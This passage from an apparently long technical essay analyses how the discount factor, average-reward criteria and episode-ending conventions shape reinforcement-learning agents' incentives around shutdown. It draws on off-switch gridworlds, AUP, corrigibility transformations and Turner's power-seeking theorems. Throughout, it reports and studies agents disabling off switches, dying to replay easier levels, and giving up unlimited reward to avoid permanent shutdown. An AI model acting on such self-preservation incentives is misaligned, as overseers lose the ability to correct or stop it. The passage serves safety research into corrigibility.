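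Their remedy was to stop assuming that the end is worth zero. They added an explicit off state to the recorded runs and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, r_off. The return from the final step then becomes

r_T + γr_off/(1−γ)

where r_T is the reward for the last action. If the experts finish their runs on purpose, the off state comes to look expert-like and earns more. If they avoid ending, it earns less. With this change the arm learned its tasks quickly. The formula also shows how sensitive the result is to γ: at γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in r_off moves the value of ending by 9.9. Kostrikov and colleagues found that plugging the formula in directly was much less stable than letting the algorithm learn the off state's value from experience.

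In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the example into a pair of tests. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop at once. An agent that has learned from the demonstrations passes both tests, while a biased one passes only the test that matches its bias.

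Three implementations of GAIL were each run with 15 random seeds. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. All three were nominally the same algorithm and learned from the same kind of demonstrations, but an observer could have concluded that two of them valued survival and the third valued ending the episode.

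Learning a reward for the off state can still fail when an episode can end in more than one way. Jena and colleagues trained agents in small simulated rooms. In one, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode whether or not the red door was open. Agents with negative rewards settled on poor policies in rooms like this. So did agents with a learned off-state reward, because every ending led to the same off state.

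Jena and colleagues got better results in these rooms with a reward that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1−D). In an idealized version, expert actions receive a reward of R and all others receive −R. Each loop then includes a loss as well as a gain, and finishing gives a higher return than looping at every γ. So changing the reward formula can remove the threshold without making the agent less patient.

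Survival bias is still a practical concern. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes agents that "stay alive" to collect positive rewards and never complete a manipulation task. It describes a remedy that caps the learned reward and then subtracts the cap, so that every reward is negative. This suits tasks in which only success ends the episode. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the negative rewards would give the agent a reason to drop it.

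### Dying to avoid a harder level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and scores by eating birdseed. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to die at a precise moment near the end of Level 1. The game then sends them back to replay part of that level, where they score more than they would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

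This agent was not seeking shutdown. Dying let it keep playing the same game, so the value of dying was the value of a replay. Its γ was 0.99, but we can learn little about patience from this case because the agent had not yet learned how to score on Level 2, and greater patience cannot make an agent pursue rewards that its estimates leave out. Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum that no human player would get stuck in.

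They also gave one group of agents a penalty for dying on Level 1 that was 15,000 larger than the highest discounted return an agent could earn in an episode, so no later points could make up for dying. These agents died much less often, but their death rate did not appear to be falling to zero, and sometimes an agent got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly.

Saunders and colleagues traced a similar failure in the game Pong to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid a forbidden zone, it no longer encountered examples of how bad the zone was, and its network gradually lost what it had learned. When the researchers froze the network and made the agent always pick its top-rated action, the errors disappeared. Preferences inferred from rewards and γ can therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves while it is still learning.

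### Off switches in gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time, with an off switch. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. The direct route crosses a square that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until step 100, while it continues to lose a point per step. A detour crosses a button that disables the freezing. The designers wanted the agent to ignore the button.

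According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if nothing interrupts the agent. The detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. We can use these figures to calculate each route's value to an agent that takes interruptions into account.

| γ | Press the button | Take the direct route |
|---|---|---|
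| 1 | 38 | −29 |
| 0.99 | 33.4 | −12.3 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

The preference switches at a γ of about 0.84. Below that, the agent prefers the direct route because avoiding four extra steps before the goal matters more than the risk of a long freeze. The comparison also depends on the time limit. If the episode could last 1,000 steps, an undiscounted agent would value the direct route at −479 instead of −29.

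Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, with γ = 0.99, though they scored the task without discounting. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. The rewards and γ were the same for both, so the difference came from how the two algorithms learn.

A2C learns from the results of its own behaviour, including interruptions, so it learns that the freezing square lowers its reward. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action separately. When the freezing mechanism replaced the agent's move "left" with "up", Rainbow recorded "up". Its estimate for "left" therefore came only from occasions when it actually moved left, and the interruptions did not lower it. Leike and colleagues had to alter their code slightly to get this result. If the program had recorded the move that the agent proposed, the interruptions would have lowered Rainbow's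 estimate for "left".

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) extends the task with two freezing squares, each with a button. One square represents an official shutdown channel, and the agent should accept shutdown there and disable the other. Ordinary actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, almost never did this. Small or large bonuses for accepting shutdown did not help, and neither did forcing the agent to accept signals from the official channel. Agents trained on a transformed goal usually behaved as intended.

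The transformed goal has γ = 0, so the agent considers only the reward for its next action. That reward is the action's long-run value under the original goal, calculated as if the agent will reject shutdown, plus a small bonus for accepting it, so the distant future still affects the agent's choice. The success is therefore evidence for the new reward, and it does not show that an agent with the original reward would accept shutdown if someone lowered its γ.

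Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies a learner that can remove its supervisor. The learner can fetch water for simulated people or do its own task, and the supervisor ends the run if the learner proposes something harmful. Balogh derives how small the reward for helping must be, relative to the learner's own reward, before the learner switches the supervisor off. The model uses γ = 0.95, so this threshold is for a single discount factor.

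### A penalty for disabling the switch

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tried to deter this kind of interference with a general penalty on side effects. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent auxiliary rewards unrelated to its task and penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them, compared with doing nothing.

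In Turner and colleagues' off-switch task, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and it can reach its goal only by disabling it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and being off gives 0, so a standard learner gets more reward by disabling the switch at any γ above 0. The standard Q-learner did disable it. The researchers counted leaving the switch alone as the best outcome, even though the agent then fails its task.

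Their simplest penalty failed because it compares disabling the switch now with waiting a single step, and one step of discounting at their γ of 0.996 changes the value very little. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that the agent stays on. Disabling the switch makes this reward worth 1/(1−γ) = 250. The penalty assumes that after waiting, the agent would do whatever best served the auxiliary reward, which means disabling the switch on the next step. Waiting is therefore worth γ/(1−γ) = 249, and the penalty for disabling the switch now is only 1.

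The full version of AUP uses a model to look several steps ahead. It compares doing nothing throughout, which leads to shutdown, with disabling the switch and then doing nothing. The difference is now 1/(1−γ), or 250.

A higher γ widens the gap between the two penalties, since the first is 1 at every γ. It also reduces the weaker penalty further, because AUP divides the penalty by the value of waiting. At γ = 0.996 and the usual penalty weight of 0.67, the penalty for disabling the switch is less than 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 for the goal. At γ = 0.9 it would be about 0.07.

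Turner and colleagues tested seven agents. Full AUP left the switch alone, as did a variant that compared each outcome with what would have happened had the agent never acted at all. The other five disabled it:

- the standard learner, which had no penalty;
- the version that compared only one step ahead;
- a version that compared each outcome with the starting state;
- a version that penalized only losses of ability, which missed the problem because avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can do;
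- relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes making states harder to reach and also counts only losses.

They also varied γ for the one-step version. At low γ, the auxiliary values depended so heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings that it received a large penalty just for moving. In a task with a crate that could be pushed into a corner, the agent did best when γ was about 0.996, and worse as γ approached 1 because the auxiliary values took more experience to learn. The agent refrained from disabling the off switch only when the penalty weight was above 1, and at those weights it never finished an episode by reaching a goal.

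The sweep does not isolate the effect of patience, because the same γ applied to both the task reward and the auxiliary values used to compute the penalty. Lowering γ made the agent give less weight to future rewards and also changed what the penalty measured.

### Staying on without a reason in the reward

An agent may keep itself running even when its rewards don't encourage this. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recorded runs. They replaced the rewards in recordings of the Hopper robot with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The trained agents still kept the robot upright longer than an agent trained to copy the recordings. Similar effects appeared with several algorithms and dozens of datasets.

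Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism and to the way people collect data. Offline algorithms assume anything missing from the recordings is bad, which stops agents from relying on untested actions. Recordings often end when something goes wrong, so the agent has no data on what follows a failure and avoids failing. One algorithm they examined assigns the lowest possible return to any run that ends early. This amounts to setting T very low, although nobody wrote that into the reward. Long survival is therefore weak evidence that an agent is patient, or even that it gets positive reward for being on.

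Agents can also end their episodes too early because they overlook the risk of ending. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reach goals by comparing the futures that follow its actions. The comparison shows which futures are relatively likely but omits the total probability that the episode lasts long enough for any of them to occur, so the agent overestimates the value of risky actions. Including this probability improved both survival and goal-reaching in simulated navigation and locomotion. The error resembles AIXI's tendency to underestimate dangers it has so far survived. Correcting it changes the agent's estimate of its survival but leaves γ unchanged.

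*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the risk of shutdown to make an agent obey rules. Its algorithm treats each violation as if it could send the agent into a permanent off state. It multiplies γ by a factor α that falls as violations mount, so 1−α acts as the chance of shutdown at each step. If γ is 0.99 and violations hold α at 0.9, the agent's effective horizon is about 9 steps instead of 100. This deters violations only if the agent values its future above the off state.

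### Experiments that vary γ

*Learning to Explore* (2026) reports training language-model agents at seven values of the discount factor γ, from 0.5 to 1. The agents could gather information for as long as they liked before making a final decision. In every environment, the average number of steps rose with γ. At low γ, the reward for exploring shrank and the agents went straight for the goal. At γ close to 1, they took much longer and collected redundant information that interfered with good decisions. *ProCredit* also found shorter runs under discounting. In both studies the agents ended their runs by finishing a task, so neither result shows how they would respond if someone else tried to stop them.

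*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) compares changing γ with interrupting the agent at random. The agent crosses a grid beside a cliff while occasional gusts push it towards the edge. If it falls, it receives a large penalty and returns to the start. Changing γ changed the best policy, and without wind the best route became shorter as γ rose. Sending the agent back to the start at random moments during training made it learn faster but left its final policy the same. Frequent interruption during training therefore does not necessarily change what an agent ends up preferring.

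Whether γ affects such a choice can depend on when the reward arrives. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers tasks that pay 1 for success and nothing otherwise. If every episode lasts exactly H steps and pays at the end, discounting multiplies every return by the same γ^H and does not change the ranking of the plans. If success ends the episode early, at step t, the return is γ^t, and the agent favours plans that finish sooner.

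A shutdown-seeking agent makes the same trade-off between speed and certainty when it decides how long to prepare. At γ = 1, the value of each plan equals its chance of success, however long the run lasts.

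## How discounted and average reward treat shutdown differently

Average reward can rank policies even when their total rewards are infinite, because it compares their long-run reward per step:

ρ = lim (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(N−1))/N as N grows without limit

If chance is involved, each r is an expected reward.

### The limit of patience

We can also get average reward from discounted value by making the agent more patient. Since the discount weights sum to 1/(1−γ), multiplying the discounted value V by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. As γ approaches 1, the weight spreads over more steps and (1−γ)V approaches the average reward ρ. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) includes the factor 1−γ in its definition of value, so its optimal values converge to the best average reward.

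Dewanto and Gallagher give an expansion that also shows what the average leaves out:

V = ρ/(1−γ) + b + e

The error e shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. The bias b is the total reward the agent gains or loses relative to its long-run average before its reward settles at that average. A robot that takes a penalty of K at the start and earns 1 per step forever has ρ = 1 and b = −K. A robot that earns 1 per step for n steps and then shuts down permanently has ρ = 0 and b = n. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while b stays fixed, so any difference in average reward eventually outweighs any difference in bias.

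### Permanent shutdown

Suppose nobody ever restarts the robot. Let q be the chance that it is never shut down, ρ_on its average reward if it runs forever, and ρ_off its reward per step in the off state. Then

ρ = q·ρ_on + (1−q)·ρ_off

The reward the robot collects before shutdown doesn't affect the average, because a finite total averaged over infinitely many steps is 0. If the reward for being off is also 0, the value is q·ρ_on.

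This average-reward agent gains nothing by delaying shutdown. Whether it sorts parcels for one step or a million before it is shut down permanently, its long-run average reward is 0. A discounting agent with γ = 0.999999 would value those million steps at about 632,000 units of reward.

Yet the average-reward agent would give up any finite amount of reward to avoid shutdown forever. If giving up K now makes shutdown impossible, its average rises from 0 to 1, however large K is. It would also give up any finite amount to raise q from 0.500 to 0.501. A robot with γ = 0.99 would give up at most 100 to rule out shutdown completely. The average-reward agent's willingness is unlimited only for one-off losses. If it had to give up f at every step, its average would fall to 1−f, so it would refuse any f above 1.

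Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give an example with the same structure. An agent can circle through three states for an average reward of 2/3 per step, or leave for a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. One route to that state loses K reward and the other gains 2. Both routes have an average reward of 1, so an agent that maximizes average reward may take the one that loses K, however large K is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) also used average reward when they proved, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

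A one-off payment for shutdown has no effect on a robot that maximizes average reward either. Under discounting, the robot keeps working if r > (1−γ)T, where r is its average reward per step for working and T is the payment. With T fixed, (1−γ)T falls to 0 as γ approaches 1, so an average-reward robot stays on if r is positive, whether the designer offers 50 units or 50 million. To change its choice, the designer would have to pay it on every step it is off. In another of Yu and Heidt's examples, an agent can stay where it is for 0 per step or move permanently to a state that also pays 0, with a single reward of +1 or −1 for moving. The average reward is 0 in every case, so their basic algorithm may accept the penalty or miss the bonus.

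An agent that would accept any finite loss of reward to avoid shutdown forever may still have no reason to hurry. If nobody can shut it down before step 1,000,000, it gets the same average reward whether it disables the switch at step 1 or step 999,999. If waiting makes success more likely and there is no deadline, the agent may wait forever, like the undiscounted agent that never finished preparing for its shutdown. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes this problem as "immortal agents are lazy". A risk of shutdown in the meantime gives the agent a reason to hurry, because each step of waiting then lowers q.

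### A hazard that nothing can remove

Now suppose that the chance of shutdown is at least p > 0 on every step, whatever the robot does. Its chance of surviving N steps is at most (1−p)^N, which falls to 0 as N grows. So q is 0 for every policy, and the robot's average is ρ_off whether it sorts parcels, sits idle or smashes the parcels. Halving the chance of shutdown on each step would not change this average.

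This indifference holds only if the hazard stays above some fixed level. If the robot could halve the hazard after each step, starting from 1%, it would have about a 98% chance of never being shut down, and it would accept any one-off loss of reward to do so. Doubt about the hazard has a similar effect. Even a robot that is 99.9% sure the hazard is permanent ranks its plans entirely by what they would achieve in the other 0.1% of cases, because all plans tie if the hazard is permanent. An agent that maximizes average reward might therefore seem indifferent to shutdown until it found a slight chance of avoiding it forever.

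### Criteria that value delay

Undiscounted total reward distinguishes between many of these tied plans. If every policy eventually leads to an off state with zero reward, the total is finite, and an agent that maximizes it prefers a million steps of work to a single step, and a lower risk of shutdown to a higher one.

Total reward also suits tasks that the designer wants finished. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at the far end. Staying at the start costs 1 per step, while the five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An agent that minimizes total cost goes to the goal and stops, because that costs 15 in total and staying at the start forever has infinite total cost. An agent with a discount factor below about 0.916 stays at the start forever, so it keeps running even though finishing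 would have a lower total cost.

Total reward still leaves ties because it ignores when rewards arrive, so an undiscounted agent whose only reward is for pressing its switch doesn't care when it presses. Blackwell optimality breaks ties like this one. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best at every discount factor γ from some value below 1 up to, but not including, 1. Pressing at once is best at every γ below 1, so a Blackwell-optimal agent presses at once.

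In effect, this criterion compares average reward first, then bias, then finer differences in timing. The table applies the criteria to four plans for a robot that earns 1 per step while on and 0 while off.

| Plan | Value at γ = 0.99 | Average reward | Total reward | Blackwell ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off after 1 step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4th |
| 1% chance of shutdown after each step | 50 | 0 | 100 | 3rd |
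| Off after 1,000,000 steps | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2nd |
| Pay 1,000 now and never be shut down | −900 | 1 | Infinite | 1st |

Under Blackwell optimality, the agent values delaying shutdown, but there is still no limit on how much reward it would give up to avoid shutdown permanently. Because it still ranks plans by average reward first, it would choose the plan that permanently avoids shutdown even if doing so meant giving up a trillion units of reward.

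An agent with a fixed γ below 1 always has a limit on how much reward it will give up to avoid shutdown. If it faces immediate shutdown, it gives up K in reward for permanent safety only if γ is above 1 − 1/K, which is 0.999 when K is 1,000. If shutdown would otherwise come after a million steps, γ must be above about 0.999995. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite Markov decision process has a threshold above which any policy that is optimal under discounting is also Blackwell optimal. But the threshold differs between problems, and here a large enough K puts it arbitrarily close to 1. So a designer can't pick one γ that makes an agent Blackwell optimal in every problem. Very high values also cause trouble in practice. Dewanto and Gallagher note that computers work with finite precision and may lose the small differences that Blackwell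 optimality relies on.

### Shutdown followed by a restart

If someone always turns the robot back on, shutdown is only an interruption. Suppose each episode pays 10 on its first step and 1 on every later step, and a restart takes one unpaid step. If the robot ends every episode after n steps, its average reward is

(10 + (n−1))/(n+1) = 1 + 8/(n+1)

The average reward is 5 for n = 1, about 3.7 for n = 2, and close to 1 for very long episodes. An agent that maximizes average reward therefore ends every episode after one step. An agent that counts only the current episode never ends it, because one more step always gives a reward of 1 and ending gives none.

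At ordinary discount factors, whether a discounting agent prefers to stay in its current episode depends on whether it counts rewards after the restart. If it does, ending each episode after one step is worth 10/(1−γ²) and never ending one is worth 10 + γ/(1−γ), so the agent prefers to restart whenever γ is above 1/9.

Unlike with permanent shutdown, small penalties matter here because the agent incurs one at every restart. A penalty of c per restart changes the average reward to 1 + (8−c)/(n+1). If c is above 8, the agent does best never to end an episode. A slow restart has the same effect if it takes more than nine steps without reward.

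The average-reward agent's choice also depends on its being certain that it will be restarted. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each time that nobody turns it back on. If it keeps ending its episodes, it will eventually stay off forever, so its average reward is 0. Never ending an episode gives an average of 1, so the agent now ends none. The same risk has little effect on an agent with γ = 0.99, which still prefers repeated restarts, valued at about 502, to a single endless episode, valued at 109.

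Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested what happens when agents count rewards received after a reset. They trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible and reset them when they were about to fall or had flipped over, with a penalty of 10 each time. Some agents counted all later reward, while others counted reward only up to the reset. They then ran each trained agent for 10,000 steps.

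With the learning algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), the humanoid robot that counted reward after a reset was reset 163.5 times on average and earned 8.01 per step. The robot that counted only reward from the current episode was reset 1.4 times and earned 6.16. Most of the other comparisons also showed more resets and more reward when agents counted reward after a reset, but the two-legged HalfCheetah trained with SAC was reset less often. Both groups of agents used discounting, so the experiment shows the effect of counting reward after a reset and does not compare discounted with average reward.

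Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the SAC humanoid's resets from 215.3 to 2.2 and barely changed its reward per step, excluding the penalty. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues let the agents decide when to reset. Many did about as well as agents with fixed reset rules, but the humanoid did much worse with every algorithm. An agent may therefore leave a reset button unused only because it has not learned when resetting would help.

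Researchers who train agents on average reward usually treat the end of an episode as a restart. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, explain that without a restart the agent would receive 0 forever after the episode ended, making its average reward 0. They return a fallen robot to the start and subtract a "reset cost" from its reward. Of the five fixed costs they tested on a four-legged robot called Ant, ranging from 0 to 500, a cost of 10 worked best. Their method instead sets a target for how often resets may happen and adjusts the cost to meet it. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) bases the cost on the agent's recent rewards, and describes how to define an optimal cost as an open question. According to *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), it also matters which time step the cost is applied to.

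*Deep SPI* (2025) formally states the restart assumption that the agent always eventually reaches an unrewarded reset state and always returns from there to the start. An agent trained under this assumption never experiences permanent shutdown, so even if it readily accepts resets, that tells us little about how it would respond to being switched off permanently.

### Choosing a criterion

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting is the wrong objective for tasks that never end. A policy is usually called optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state. Large problems require function approximation, in which a model such as a neural network covers many states with too few parameters to represent every policy. Of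 the policies it can represent, one may be better than another in some states and worse in others, so there may be no best one. Average reward gives each policy a single score, so all of them can be ranked.

A designer could also score a policy by its discounted value at the starting state. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the early part of a task that never ends. They consider weighting each state's value by how often the agent visits that state in the long run, but then the score is proportional to average reward at every γ, so the discount factor no longer affects how policies rank.

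The argument against measuring value from the starting state is strong for a data centre's cooling system, which runs continuously and can recover from most mistakes. It is weaker when shutdown is permanent. If every policy ends in the off state, then a score that weights states by how much time the agent spends in them in the long run is the same for every policy. The agent's choices matter only before shutdown, so it is reasonable to measure value from the starting state.

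Average reward is also harder to learn. Under discounting, each round of a standard calculation shrinks the errors in the value estimates by at least a factor of γ. Average reward lacks this guarantee, which *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) identifies as the main technical difficulty. Many fundamental statistical questions about average reward also remain open, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But Hisaki and Ono's average-reward agent matched or beat SAC with its best discount factor on five of six simulated robots. SAC needed γ = 0.999 on one of them and did better with 0.99 on the others, so it is useful in practice not to have to choose γ.

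A compromise is to keep discounting but subtract an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Wan and colleagues found that this improved or preserved performance across a wide range of continuing tasks. The subtraction is safe in those tasks because every policy runs forever. If an agent could enter a permanent off state worth 0, the subtraction would change the value of staying on but not the value of being off, which could make an agent that preferred to stay on prefer to be off.

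Yu and Heidt's algorithms handle irreversible choices directly. Their basic algorithm divides the states into regions where the agent can remain, learns the best average reward in each, and then decides whether to stay or leave. It must be given the possible moves between states in advance. Because it ignores reward earned along the way, they also developed a version that accounts for bias. Better algorithms of this kind would make an agent better at finding ways to stay on forever, however large the one-off loss of reward. A designer who wants to limit that loss therefore has a reason to keep γ below 1.

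Hutter compares average reward over a whole life with discounted value late in that life, allowing any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum. He proves that if both values converge, their limits are equal, even if some events are irreversible, such as a robot losing an arm. But the theorem compares values along a single history and does not imply that the two criteria lead to the same choices. For example, both values are 0 after a permanent shutdown, no matter how much reward the agent would have given up to prevent it.

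Hutter favours weights that fall more slowly than γ^k, such as 1/(k(k+1)) for step k. An agent with these weights looks further ahead as it ages and needs no fixed horizon. It also sticks to its plans, because each step's weight stays the same as time passes. The total weight from step k onward is k+1 times the weight of step k alone. If the agent receives a reward of 1 per step while on and 0 while off, it would give up as much as 11 units of reward at step 10 to avoid permanent shutdown, and 1,001 units at step 1,000. Operators who tested the off switch only when the agent was new would underestimate how strongly it would resist later.

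## How patience changes the share of goals that favour staying on

The earlier examples assumed particular rewards and showed what an agent would do at each γ. But developers may not know what goal a trained system will have. Some researchers therefore start from the environment and ask for what share of possible reward functions avoiding shutdown is optimal. Patience can raise that share, though how much depends heavily on the reward in the off state.

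### Shuffling rewards among states

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues give each state a reward that the agent receives on every step it spends there. This includes the off state, so an agent that enters it collects that state's reward forever.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so the share is counted over the different ways of assigning one set of numbers to the states. Suppose a robot can move to the off state, to room A or to room B, and must then stay there. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1 per step. There are six ways to assign them. The off state gets the 3 in two of these, so the robot switches itself off in those two and stays on in the other four. The discount factor γ makes no difference here, because each option gives a constant reward from the next step onwards.

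A swapping argument gives the same answer without listing cases. In any assignment that gives the off state the highest reward, exchanging that reward with either room A's or room B's produces an assignment under which the robot stays on. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to two that favour staying on.

"Most" has a precise and fairly weak meaning in these theorems. One option beats another for most reward functions if, whatever reward values we start with, at least as many shuffles of those values strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second, so a tie is enough. Turner and colleagues also prove when the reverse claim fails, which means that for some sets of values, strictly more shuffles favour the first option. The definition counts every shuffle equally, but they note that in practice designers may be more likely to specify some shuffles than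 others.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues also define a measure of how much an agent can achieve from a given state, which they write in capitals as POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the average runs over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front turns a discounted total into a reward per step.

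In their small example, each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1. An agent in the off state gets the same draw forever, so the off state's POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. In another state, the agent can stay or move permanently to a neighbouring state. It picks the better of two draws, so this state's POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher draw.

Neither figure depends on γ. The gap in total value does:

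γ/(1−γ) × (2/3 − 1/2) = γ/(1−γ) × 1/6

A more patient agent stands to lose more on average, 16.5 at γ = 0.99 compared with 1.5 at γ = 0.9, while the measure of its options stays the same.

Patience can even lower POWER. In a third state, the agent can stay or visit a neighbour, but it must return immediately after a visit. POWER there is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1. A myopic agent cares mainly about the next step, for which it can choose between two rewards. A patient agent also cares about later steps, and it can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step.

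The action that leads to more POWER is also not always the one that more goals favour. Turner and colleagues give a case in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The first action keeps an extra option open, but for most goals it is a detour. POWER averages how well the agent can do across goals, so a minority of goals can make it high.

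### Results for every γ and for average reward

Some of the theorems hold at every γ, but they require a strict symmetry between two actions. Some relabelling of the states reachable through one action must turn every pattern of visits available there into a pattern available through the other, with the same timing. The agent must also have no other way of reaching those states. Discounting then affects both actions equally, so it doesn't change how they compare. Turner and colleagues say these symmetries are hard to satisfy.

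Shutdown easily breaks the symmetry theorem's conditions. In Turner and colleagues' example environment, the agent can switch off in one step but must pass through an entrance before it can settle in a room. No plan that goes through the entrance reaches a final state as quickly as shutting down does. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents the preference against shutdown in this environment as holding at every γ. The symmetry theorem does not establish that, and Turner and colleagues rely on average reward when they argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

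The result for average reward requires much weaker assumptions, because rewards collected along the way no longer count and only where the agent ends up matters. Turner and colleagues prove that if the off state is one of at least three states where the agent could stay forever, agents that maximize average reward tend to end up somewhere other than the off state. Since an agent cannot leave the off state once it enters, ending up elsewhere means avoiding shutdown altogether.

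This result does not automatically hold when γ is just below 1. Suppose a robot can switch itself off or walk down a corridor of ten states and then settle in one of several rooms. Every state gives a reward of 0 except one, which gives −1.

- If the −1 is on the off state, the robot stays on at every γ.
- If it is on one of the ten corridor states, a discounting robot switches itself off to avoid the loss, even at γ = 0.999999. An average-reward robot ignores a single loss and is indifferent.
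- If it is anywhere else, the robot can avoid it or has already received it, and the options tie.

Under discounting, ten shuffles favour shutdown and one favours staying on. Under average reward, one favours staying on and none favours shutdown. This reward function is unusual, but the formal definition of "most" has to hold for every starting set of numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1 also does so at any γ close enough to 1. They only conjecture the stronger claim that an optimal agent with γ near 1 will usually gather resources at the expense of other agents.

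### How the share moves

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that if rewards come from a continuous distribution, the probability that a given action is optimal changes continuously with γ between 0 and 1. A single goal may switch abruptly from favouring shutdown to favouring survival, as the parcel robot's did at 0.98. But different goals switch at different values of γ, so the share of goals that favour survival changes smoothly.

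One of Turner's examples fits shutdown closely. One action leads straight to a state where the agent stays forever, which we can read as the off state. The other leads to an intermediate state, where the agent then chooses between two lasting states. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the share of goals that favour the second action is (3+γ)/6, where γ is the discount factor. This share is one half when γ is 0 and only the next step counts, and it rises towards two thirds as γ approaches 1.

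The same calculation works for longer routes. If the agent must pass through m states before it can settle in any of n rooms, the share that favours staying on is

(1−γ^m)/2 + γ^m × n/(n+1)

The first term comes from the rewards the agent receives on the way to the rooms. On average, these are no better than the off state's reward. The second term comes from the rooms, where the agent can choose.

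| γ | 1 step away, 2 rooms | 10 steps away, 9 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 66.5% | 86% |
| 0.999 | 66.7% | 90% |

When the rooms are close, patience has had most of its effect by γ = 0.9, but when they are ten steps away, the share rises most between 0.9 and 0.99. An agent's options can affect what it does only if it is patient enough to care about them.

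More than half of goals can still favour staying on when the agent is myopic. Turner proves that when γ is 0 and nothing is random, all actions are equally likely to be optimal. If shutdown is one of five actions, a myopic agent therefore avoids it for four fifths of goals.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) turned this kind of counting into a general theorem. Suppose each goal that makes an agent choose A can be rearranged into n different goals that make it choose B, and no two starting goals share any of these rearranged goals. Then at least n times as many goals lead to B as to A, so B's share is at least n/(n+1), ignoring ties. The agent doesn't have to be optimal. The theorem even covers a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only on a 1. But changing the input must change the choice, a property Turner and Tadepalli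 call retargetability. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always picks death, whatever its goal, because that agent is not retargetable.

### Goals that fit the training

Developers train an agent towards a particular goal, so counting all possible goals may seem irrelevant. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals for which the agent's behaviour during training would have been optimal.

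The same training can fit more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so it could have learned either to get the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it saw in training. The goals in the set can assign any non-negative rewards to the new states, because those rewards never affected the agent's behaviour in training.

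1. Take a goal under which shutting down is optimal. The off state pays its reward once, on arrival.
2. Pick another new state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. Let N be the number of times it would visit that state, with later visits discounted. (An arrival on the very next step counts as 1.)
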